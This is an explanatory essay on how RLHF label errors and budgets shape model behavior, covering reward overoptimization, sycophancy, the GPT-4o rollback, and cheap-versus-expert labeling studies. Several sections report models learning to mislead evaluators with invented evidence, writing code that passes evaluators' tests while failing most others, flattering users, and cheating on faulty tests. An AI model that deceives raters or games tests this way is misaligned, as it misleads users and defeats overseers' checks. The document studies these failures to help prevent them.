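The model makes more of the mistakes that its raters miss. When raters label a fixed set of items, a misconception they share causes errors only on the items it affects. But RLHF makes high-scoring responses more common, so wrong answers that raters approve become more frequent during training, even if they were rare at first.

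### A reward model that overrates confident mistakes

Suppose a language model answers legal questions. Before RLHF, 70% of its answers are correct, 25% are visibly wrong, and 5% are wrong but confident, citing an invented case. Raters without legal training prefer a correct answer to a visible mistake 73% of the time, but they prefer a confident mistake to a correct answer just as often. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 73% preference corresponds to a one-point difference in score, so the reward model gives visible mistakes 0, correct answers 1 and confident mistakes 2.

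Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard formula for what training then does. In the ideal case, it multiplies the share of each response by a factor that depends on its score r, and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

share after training ∝ share before training × e^(βr)

Here β measures how strongly training favors a high score over staying close to the original model.

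| Training pressure β | Correct | Visibly wrong | Confidently wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 75% | 10% | 15% | 1.05 |
| 2 | 63% | 3% | 33% | 1.30 |
| 3 | 41% | 1% | 58% | 1.58 |
| 5 | 9% | 0% | 91% | 1.91 |

Accuracy rises to a peak of about 76% while training mostly removes visible mistakes, then collapses. The average score keeps rising, so a lab that watches only the score will think the model is still improving. By contrast, a classifier trained on the same raters' judgments to accept or reject the original answers would misjudge only the 5% that are confident mistakes.

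The reward model would also pass some obvious checks. Given a correct and a wrong answer from the original model, it scores the correct one higher 83% of the time, and the average score is 1 for correct answers and 0.33 for wrong ones. But Shapira and colleagues prove that a behavior becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among responses that show it than among the rest. A few very high scores can dominate that average. At β = 2, it is 9.9 for wrong answers and 7.4 for correct ones, so training would make wrong answers more common.

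A lab can run into this problem without training the language model. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and the lab keeps the one with the highest score. If each answer has a 5% chance of being a confident mistake, and such mistakes outscore all other answers, the chance that the lab keeps a mistake when N is 16 is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%.

Shapira and colleagues apply the theory to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. If raters reward agreement, the reward model learns to reward it too, and optimization amplifies sycophancy. The effect nearly disappears when the original model almost always corrects the false belief, because training then has little sycophancy to amplify. They derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its original level. A lab can use such a penalty only for a bias it already knows about.

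### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Even perfect labels don't remove the problem entirely, because a reward model can misjudge responses unlike those in its training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labeled without error according to the gold model's scores. As they optimized responses against a small model, the gold score first rose and then fell, which they call overoptimization.

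For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed

R = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the responses have moved from the original model's, and a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to its starting value at d = a/b, so going twice as far as the best point wipes out the entire gain. The researchers chose this formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets, which makes the decline more gradual. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

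These results are a reason to care about the number of labels as well as their quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. Using four times as many comparisons helped, while training on the same ones four times did not. A small set of flawless expert labels can therefore leave gaps in the reward model that training will exploit.

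Gao and colleagues also show why random error is less dangerous here. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Selecting for a high score then also selects for lucky noise, so true quality rises by only a fraction of the increase in score:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The real fraction is never negative, so this kind of noise can make the real gain smaller than it appears but can't make the responses worse. The decline in their experiments must have had another cause, such as errors that favored particular kinds of response.

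Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues prove the upper limit mentioned earlier, which in full is

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, σ the spread of true quality among responses, and p the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit that depends on M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. On average, at most 2pM of those responses are relevant to the prompt, and the number of random draws limits how far above average the best one can be. If p is 1%, the limit is 3.3σ for 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ for a million.

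The proof also suggests that K, which sets how far to optimize, should grow in step with ln(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the information in the labels, and a larger one risks over-optimization.

The same upper limit applies when raters make random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model. If a lab chooses its comparisons well, its gain can still grow at the same rate, although the noise makes the gain smaller. But the theorem assumes that errors are independent and that raters are more likely to choose the better response in every pair. If raters share a preference for confident mistakes, the comparisons measure what they like instead of what is true, and the guarantee no longer applies.

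### Testing the effect on people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check a model's work from before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged answers to questions about long passages. The model chose one of two options and argued for it, and the evaluator had three minutes to decide which was right. In the other task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

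These evaluators had good reason to be careful. They earned $3 for each correct judgment about a passage and $1.50 for each wrong one, so someone who was always right and used the full three minutes on each passage would earn $60 an hour. The researchers had also dropped candidates who did badly in a trial round.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models: a general one trained on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers, and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programs, the reward depended only on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate the evaluators' habits. The "wrong answers approved" column covers questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

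| Task and reward | Change in share of answers approved | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers in all three cases, but the answers were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' accuracy fell from slightly better than chance to worse than chance. The calculations in earlier sections treated a rater's error rate as fixed, but here training the model raised it. A lab that measures its raters' accuracy before RLHF can't assume it will be the same afterwards.

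The trained model defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and its arguments were self-contradictory less often than before. Its programs were harder to read and good at passing the evaluators' tests. One passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so they weren't trying less hard.

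The researchers also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### A dispute over the experiment

The results for questions about passages are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models didn't receive the passages at all, so they couldn't be used to check whether answers were correct. The language model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and training could reward almost nothing except persuasive argument.

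Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model but used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and supplied the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on more than the missing text.

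*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original researchers defend their setup as realistic. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that human raters with a few minutes can't check a long document. The second point is a reasonable defense of withholding the text from the reward model, because raters often judge answers without checking the sources. It doesn't explain why the language model should also lack the text, which a lab that wanted correct answers would normally provide.

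The critique covers only part of the evidence, because Chandna and colleagues retrained one of the three setups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the programming result. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment on questions is best read as a warning about what happens when raters can't check an answer and the model can't find the right one. The size of the effect in ordinary RLHF remains uncertain.

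*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in another experiment. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but on questions about politics it also increased the use of vague "weasel words" by about 10% and of unverified claims by about 4%.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI encountered this problem in a released product in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

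User ratings are about the cheapest labels a company can get. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. But users can't easily rate an answer down for a mistake they don't notice, and they may rate it up because it agrees with them.

Before OpenAI released the update, automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and none of the release checks tested for it. OpenAI went with the users' ratings and launched the update. It finished the rollout on April 25, changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

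A few informed people had warned of a problem that did not show up in a much larger number of user ratings. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavior problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release. It committed to blocking releases based on human judgment even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch.

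OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from the effects of the other changes. Chandna and colleagues also point out that training on users' reactions differs from training on paid raters' judgments. Paid raters can follow instructions to penalize flattery and have less reason to enjoy it.

### How much alignment data will be needed?

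Jacob Hilton, one of Gao's co-authors, has argued that how much human feedback alignment requires is an urgent question. If labs need a lot, they will have to delegate the labeling, train and monitor raters, and guard against people who insert errors on purpose. If they need little, they could examine every example in depth and perhaps even involve the public. In practice, a lab may combine many lower-quality labels with fewer high-quality ones, so Hilton's general question is how likely each combination is to produce an aligned model.

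Hilton sees reasons to expect either answer. Larger models learn from fewer examples, and label quality may matter most in the last few rounds of training. A model that already understands what people want may need very little information to learn that it should do it. But reinforcement learning has often needed enormous amounts of data. Explaining the evaluation process to a model could make that process easier to exploit, and specialized tasks may each need their own supervision.

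Hilton estimated that RLHF projects at the time used thousands of hours of human feedback, and thought labs might be willing to pay for more than a hundred times as much. At Mercor's recent average of $110 an hour, 5,000 hours of expert work would cost $550,000, and 500,000 hours would cost $55 million. A lab that spends $1 billion a year on data could afford either if it could find enough experts.

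Hilton also distinguishes two sources of error. When a task is too hard for people to evaluate, mistaken labels reward deception, and the problem gets worse as models improve. Ordinary mistakes caused by careless work or poor instructions could also be catastrophic, but a lab can reduce them with better management.

One objection is that even perfect data doesn't determine what a model learns, because many models can fit the same labels and some will behave badly in new situations. Hilton accepts this but treats it as a separate problem. The argument about data quality is about whether training gives the highest reward to the behavior people want, not whether the model will keep behaving that way in new situations.

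*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment that supports the objection. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one faulty test, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant cheating. They kept only the honest solutions, removed the instructions to cheat, and trained the model on the resulting examples. After training, the model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind. The reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the training examples and stated an intention to pass them in about a third, so the model apparently learned to think about cheating from the honest solutions.

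This is arguably still a data problem, since the labels covered only the final code and not the reasoning. The experiment used only 146 examples in one setting, and the same data reduced cheating in two other models that already cheated a lot. The researchers don't believe this mechanism explains why leading models cheat. But the result shows that a lab can label every final answer correctly and still train the wrong habit.

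### When the model knows more than the expert

On some tasks, the expert is now the less reliable rater. Specialists answered 65% of GPQA's science questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro later scored 91.9% on a subset of them. If those rates held on the same questions and the errors were independent, the model would be right and the expert wrong on about 32% of questions, and the reverse would be true on about 5%. A lab that always sided with the expert would then replace about six correct answers with wrong ones for every mistake it fixed.

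The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* predicts that people won't be able to supervise superhuman models reliably. Exam questions are only weak evidence for this, because someone can check the model against known answers. Supervision is harder when a model proposes a new medical hypothesis or legal strategy, which even the best specialists may be unable to assess.

The budget equation cannot solve that problem because it assumes that a higher price buys a more reliable label. Here, even the most qualified person available may make the same mistakes as the rest of the profession. Expert labels then contain errors that more spending cannot remove, and RLHF can exploit them just as it exploits a crowd's errors.

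Sometimes the lab can still pay for more evaluation time. The reference answers for Wen and colleagues' reading questions came from people who had no time limit but didn't need rarer qualifications than the evaluators, who had three minutes. The lab can also run mechanical checks on code and mathematical proofs. For other tasks, it can give its experts AI assistance or rely on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a capable model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels without copying all of the supervisor's mistakes.

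## How should a training budget be split between cheap and expert labels?

The best split depends mostly on how many expert labels the budget could buy. In the most direct experiment on this question, an expert label cost ten times as much as a cheap one. When the budget could buy 65 expert labels, spending it all on cheap ones worked best. At about 250, the best split was roughly half the money on each kind, and from about 1,000 upward it was nearly all on expert labels.

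The classical theory, which never recommends mixing cheap and expert labels, doesn't predict this pattern. It doesn't account for what a language model has learned before it is trained on any labels.

### How a model can outperform its teacher

Collin Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 how much this prior knowledge matters. They trained a strong model using only the predictions of a weaker one. If the strong model had simply copied its teacher, it would have been no more accurate. But as *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, a model at the level of GPT-4 made up a substantial part of the difference between its GPT-2-level teacher and its own potential. Researchers measure this as

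performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the student achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

One explanation is that the labels mainly show the strong model which task to do. Suppose a small model, the teacher, marks answers to arithmetic problems as right or wrong and makes many mistakes. For a student model that can already do arithmetic, "mark the correct answers" is a simpler rule than the one the teacher's mistakes follow, so the student learns it first. Theorists have proposed that it helps if the student has greater capacity than its teacher, if its training discourages complicated rules more strongly, or if its training stops before it has learned the teacher's errors. But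 some errors, such as favoring longer answers, are also simple enough for a strong model to learn easily, so there is less reason to expect the student to avoid them.

Methods for learning from weak labels have improved a lot since 2023, at least in small experiments. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to label pairs of chatbot responses and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on those labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and found a method that recovered 97%.

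Several of the methods Claude found check the weak labels against what the strong model has already learned. One recovered 75% of the gap by keeping only the half of the labels that best fit the strong model's internal representation of the examples. Another recovered 78% by estimating how likely each weak label is to be wrong and combining that estimate with the strong model's own prediction.

These methods don't work everywhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but only 47% on code, and that the second-best made code results worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a percentage point, which could easily be chance.

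The search also used correct labels, although the training did not. The Claude agents couldn't see these labels, but they could submit predictions to be scored against them any number of times. A lab that wants to choose among such methods therefore needs some expert labels to test them on. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses correct labels to train a small network that predicts which of the weak model's labels are right. The strong model then trains only on the labels that the network rates most likely to be right.

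### All cheap, mixed or all expert

Burns and colleagues gave the strong model only weak labels, but a lab can usually afford some good ones too. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) asked how many it should buy. They used public datasets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as science, reading comprehension and everyday social situations. The cheap labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small language model they had first trained on 8,000 correct labels per task. The datasets' own answers served as the expert labels.

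The student was Llama-3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024. It trained on the cheap labels first and then on expert labels for different items. The researchers priced an expert label at 1 and a cheap label at 0.1, so a budget of 257 could buy 257 expert labels, 2,570 cheap ones or a mixture. The table shows the best result at each budget, averaged over three tasks. Guessing would score 50%.

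| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap share of labels | Cheap share of money | Approximate purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 170 cheap |
| 65 | 70% | 100% | 100% | 650 cheap |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | 47% | 1,220 cheap, 135 expert |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | 4% | 420 cheap, 980 expert |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% | 4,097 expert |

Mallen and Belrose report the cheap share of labels, which overstates how much of the budget should go to them. If a fraction f of the labels is cheap, their share of the money is

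0.1f / (0.1f + 1 − f)

For f = 0.9, this is 0.09 / 0.19, or 47%. For f = 0.3, it is 0.03 / 0.73, or 4%. The published fractions are rounded to one decimal place, so the 47% could be anywhere from 36% to 66%.

The researchers explain the pattern by how close the model is to learning all it can from each kind of label. With a very small budget, the lab can't buy enough labels of either kind to reach that point, and the model learns more from ten cheap labels than from one expert label. At a budget of 257, the lab can buy enough cheap labels for the model to learn most of what it can from them. More cheap labels would then add little, so the next part of the budget should go to experts. At 4,097, expert labels are sufficient on their own.

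Mixing cheap and expert labels helped much more at a budget of 257 than at 1,025. At 257, a mixture reached 77% accuracy when cheap labels cost a tenth as much as expert ones. Expert labels alone can't have exceeded 63%, because that was the best result from any combination, including expert labels only, when cheap labels cost half as much as expert ones. At 1,025, expert labels alone reached 80%, two points below the best mixture. Results varied by about two points between runs, so a lab with that budget would lose little by skipping the cheap labels.

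If a lawyer's review costs $70.50, as assumed earlier, a budget of 257 corresponds to about $18,000, 1,025 to $72,000 and 4,097 to $289,000. A lab with $100,000 is therefore in the range where experts should get nearly all the money. This is only a rough guide, because judging legal answers may require far more labels than these benchmark questions did.

### What changes the best mix

Larger models need fewer expert labels. Mallen and Belrose tested this on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with cheap labels that were 70.2% accurate. Even 1,024 expert labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, while 256 brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 92% with only ten, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepted. GPT-4o-mini isn't directly comparable, because OpenAI had already trained it to answer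 questions and the training setup was different. But the results for the two Llama models suggest that labs should switch to expert labels at a smaller budget as models grow.

When the researchers replaced the 0.5-billion-parameter labeler with a 4-billion-parameter one, cheap labels alone worked better and adding expert labels helped less.

Lowering the price of cheap labels helped mainly when the budget was too small to buy many expert labels. At a hundredth of the expert price, a budget of 17 bought enough cheap labels to reach 70% accuracy, which had taken a budget of 65 at the higher price. But in one version of the method, a budget of 4,097 was still best spent entirely on experts. Once the student has enough cheap labels, it doesn't learn much from more of them.

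Mallen and Belrose also tried to get more from the same labels:

- **Examples in the prompt.** They added two solved examples to every question, during both training and testing. This raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at a budget of 65, and from 82% to 84% at 1,025. The examples could have cheap labels, because their quality made little difference. The quality of the labels used for training mattered a lot.
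- **Expert labels for uncertain items.** After training on cheap labels, they bought expert labels for the items on which the model's prediction was closest to 50%. Accuracy rose from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257 but did not improve at the other budgets. The experts also have to wait until the first round of training ends.
- **A reward for confidence.** They added a term to the training objective that encourages the student to trust its own confident answers over the cheap labels. It didn't help.

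The prompt examples also reduce the advantage of mixing. With them, expert labels alone reached 73% at a budget of 257, compared with 77% for the best mixture. The expert-only result varied by ten points between runs, so this four-point difference is uncertain.

These numbers may not apply directly to alignment work. The experiment used no human raters, and its "expert" labels were benchmark answers treated as correct. The budgets also leave out the 8,000 correct labels needed to train each cheap labeler. At a price of 1 each, those labels would cost nearly twice the largest budget in the table. A lab could avoid this cost by using an existing AI model or a crowd, but their mistakes might differ from those of the labelers in the experiment.

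The tasks were also unusually favorable because language models see many similar questions in their original training data, so a few labels can bring out knowledge the model already has. A model that has to learn something new would probably need more labels. The experiment involved only classification. RLHF can amplify mistakes that raters share, which is a reason to spend more on experts than the table suggests.

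*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) is closer to alignment work. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, on 500 human preference comparisons, then used it to label other comparisons for DPO training. Training on human labels alone became more effective than this method once there were between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels, a range that was similar across model sizes. They expect the probe to remain better up to a larger number of human labels with training methods that tolerate noise better than DPO does.

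### Cheap labels first, expert labels last

In Mallen and Belrose's experiment, a lab with plenty of expert labels gained nothing from cheap ones. But in the medical-image experiments described earlier, adding free cheap labels beyond the crossover made the model much worse. The order of training most likely explains the difference.

Xu, James and Ryu pooled cheap and expert labels and gave every label equal weight. Suppose a lab does this with 1,000 cheap labels and 100 expert labels on a type of question that cheap raters get wrong 70% of the time. Assuming the experts are always correct, the pool contains 700 labels for the wrong answer and 400 for the right one. The model learns the wrong answer, and buying more cheap labels makes the imbalance worse. If the lab instead trains on the cheap labels first and the expert labels second, the model may still learn the mistake in the first stage,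 but it finishes training on only the 100 correct labels.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, used this order, training a small language model on cheap labels and then on correct ones. The cheap labels came from handwritten rules, such as keyword lists, which a computer applied to thousands of texts. They compared this model with one trained on the correct labels alone. The table shows accuracy for the first two tasks and an F1 score for the third, with 1 being perfect on both measures.

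| Task | Correct labels | Correct labels only | Cheap labels first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 100 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| | 401 | 0.684 | 0.726 |
| | 1,607 | 0.816 | 0.820 |
| Requests to a voice assistant | 127 | 0.753 | 0.811 |
| | 508 | 0.855 | 0.863 |
| | 2,033 | 0.898 | 0.899 |
| Unfair terms in online contracts | 12 | 0.109 | 0.153 |
| | 50 | 0.165 | 0.345 |
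| | 200 | 0.347 | 0.582 |

On the first two tasks, the benefit of cheap labels shrank to almost nothing as the number of correct labels grew, but cheap labels never hurt much. On contract terms, cheap labels still helped a great deal even when all the available correct labels were used.

None of these studies trained the same model on the same labels both ways, so the effect of order is an inference. The medical experiments used small image classifiers, which start with much less information about their task than a language model does, and that may explain part of the difference. Training in sequence also can't correct a mistake that the expert labels don't cover. If the 100 expert labels in the example were about other questions, the model would probably still give the crowd's wrong answer.

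In the same study, the value of cheap labels depended heavily on the task. On four of six older benchmarks, training on fewer than 200 correct labels matched training that also used cheap ones. Most of these tasks had only a few categories. Two of the new tasks, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories and product reviews into 31, required more than 1,000 correct labels. More accurate cheap labels also stay useful for longer. On the chemistry task, Zhang and colleagues raised the precision of their labeling rules from 55% to 63% by rewriting them with advice from a neuroscience PhD student. The number of correct labels needed to catch up, measured by F1, then rose from about 800 to 1,600.

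### Demonstrations, comparisons and small pilots

A lab also has to decide what kind of feedback to buy. Wang, Verma and colleagues (*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, 2026) compared ways to divide an annotation budget between demonstrations, which the model learns to imitate, and data for later preference training or reinforcement learning. They spent 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the budget on demonstrations and tested the resulting models on mathematics, instruction following, summarization and helpfulness.

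The exact split mattered little. For most tasks, 55% to 75% of the range of possible splits came within 10% of the best performance. Spending nothing on demonstrations was consistently worse than the other options. An earlier study by Raghavendra and colleagues found that demonstrations matter most when data is scarce and that preference data becomes more valuable as the budget grows.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a small model can be used to find a good split for a large one. The single best split often changed with model size, but the range of good splits was more stable. They therefore recommend testing the five splits on the smallest model in a family, finding those that perform within 5% or 10% of the best, and choosing the middle of that range. In tests on models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, the chosen split performed within 5% of the larger model's best result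 in 94.3% of cases, and within 10% in 97.1%.

These success rates partly reflect the generous target. With so many acceptable splits, a lab that always divided its money equally might often succeed too. If the best accuracy is 80%, a 5% tolerance allows a loss of four points, almost as much as Llama-3 8B gained in Mallen and Belrose's experiment when the budget rose from 1,025 to 4,097.

The recipe saves computing power but not labels. It tests every split at the full budget, including the all-demonstration and all-comparison splits, so a lab with no labels would have to buy the full amount of both. If they cost the same, the pilot would use twice the budget it was meant to help divide. Skipping the two extreme splits would still require one and a half times the budget. The recipe makes more sense for a lab that already has suitable data or will reuse the labels to train many models.

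Wang and colleagues did not compare cheap labels with expert ones, and a lab could easily draw the wrong conclusion about that choice from a pilot. Small models need more expert labels to elicit their knowledge, so a pilot on a small model is likely to overstate the value of cheap labels for a large one. A pilot with fewer labels is biased in the same way. In Mallen and Belrose's experiment, buying only cheap labels would have looked best in a pilot with a budget of 65, but the best plan at 4,097 was to buy no cheap labels.

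## Can a few experts make many cheap labels better?

A lab can use experts' work to improve labels that no expert will see, as well as the ones experts provide themselves. Researchers have tested several ways to do this. A small expert sample can show how often cheap labels are wrong, careful checking can remove bad labels from a large collection, and experts can concentrate on the hardest items or write criteria for cheaper raters to apply. All of these methods have produced gains, but they can still miss a mistake that the cheap raters share.

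### Estimating how often each label is wrong

A lab can adjust its training loss to correct for random label errors if it knows the error rate. But real error rates vary from item to item, and the lab can't work them out from the cheap labels alone. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates them with a small set of clean labels, which experts could provide.

The method works on ratings of single responses, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It needs two numbers for each response: μ, the probability that a rater rejects it if it is good, and ν, the probability that a rater approves it if it is bad. The steps are:

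- A small neural network guesses μ and ν for every response that has a cheap label.
- A formula turns each cheap label r, which is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, into an estimate of the true label: (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).
- The method compares these estimates with the clean labels. It pairs up responses from the two sets at the lowest total cost, where a pair costs more if the responses are dissimilar or their labels differ. Mathematicians call this optimal transport.
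- Training adjusts the network to lower that cost.
- The reward model then trains on the cheap labels, with a loss that corrects for the estimated error rates.

Let L₁ be the ordinary loss for a response if its label is "good", and L₀ the loss if its label is "bad". The corrected losses are

approved response: ((1 − ν)L₁ − μL₀) / (1 − μ − ν)

rejected response: ((1 − μ)L₀ − νL₁) / (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose raters approve 40% of bad responses of a certain kind and reject 10% of good ones. The reward model rates one such response as probably good, so L₁ is 0.2 and L₀ is 1.6. The corrected loss is then −0.08 if a rater approved the response and 2.72 if a rater rejected it. If the response is bad, the average is 0.4 × (−0.08) + 0.6 × 2.72 = 1.6, the same loss a correct label would give. Without the correction, the average would be 1.04, and the reward model would learn less from its mistake.

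The denominator, 1 − μ − ν, is J from the earlier analysis of automatic checkers, so the correction works as long as raters approve good responses more often than bad ones. The closer the denominator is to zero, the more labels the lab needs to average out the noise.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others, at rates that varied by response. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

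| Dataset | No correction | One error rate for all items | Best method without clean labels | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.100 | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.458 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.769 | 0.803 |

Estimating a separate error rate for each item helped much more than assuming one rate for all items. But the difference between the first and last columns overstates how much the clean labels themselves contributed, since the best method without clean labels achieved 75% to 89% of CleanRM's improvement.

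The clean set can also be small. On UltraFeedback, R² rose as the researchers added clean labels but leveled off once they had used about 60% of the full clean set, or 3% of the training data. Extra clean labels made a clear difference when 15% of the cheap labels were wrong, but almost none when only 5% were. When 20% of the cheap labels were wrong and the researchers used only a fifth of the clean set, R² stayed above 0.47 on UltraFeedback and above 0.80 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

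A fifth of the clean set is 1% of the training data. For a dataset the size of HelpSteer, with 37,000 responses, that would be 370 labels. At the earlier price of $70.50 per legal review, those labels would cost about $26,000, and the full 5% would cost about $130,000.

The better reward models also led to safer language models. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the share of safe responses from an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 66.5% to 79.4%.

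These tests were easier than a real project would be. The errors were simulated, and the clean labels were the datasets' own scores, some of which came from GPT-4. The method learns error rates from clean labels on similar responses, so a lab whose experts labeled only contract questions would probably get little help correcting errors on tax questions.

### Cleaning up a large collection

CleanRM keeps every cheap label and corrects for its likely error. A lab can instead discard the labels that look wrong. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* with 40 million preference comparisons from more than 40 public sources.

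The collection was of little use as it stood. In an early version of the project, the researchers added 12 million uncurated comparisons to a starting set of about 80,000, and the resulting reward model was no better than before. They then curated the data in repeated rounds:

- Human annotators check some of the comparisons.
- A group of AI models labels others, with up to eight similar human-checked comparisons as examples.
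- The researchers train a reward model on the AI models' labels and test it on the human-checked ones.
- They search the unchecked data for comparisons like those the reward model got wrong, and label these next.

Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons. The lab processed the rest of the collection automatically. It trained one reward model only on human-checked labels and compared that model's judgments with those of the best reward model so far and the AI labelers. In the end, 26 million comparisons remained.

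Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the manual work over about nine months. Each comparison took ten seconds to five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week, they would have checked roughly 80,000 to 120,000 comparisons, at a total cost of $8,000 to $84,000. This excludes unpaid annotation by several of the researchers.

Liu and colleagues tested different versions of the first round to find out which parts of the process mattered. Filtering the data with AI models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the AI models similar human-checked examples improved the results of their labeling by 0.9 points.

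In a separate test, the same annotators worked with different amounts of help.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also an AI-written description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines and AI models, under a strict protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

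The annotators labeled a different set of comparisons under each condition. These sets could differ in value by up to 0.6 points, so unaided human judgment may not have helped. Under the full protocol, annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and have an AI model run any code. They could consult AI models on other questions, but they had to make the final decision themselves.

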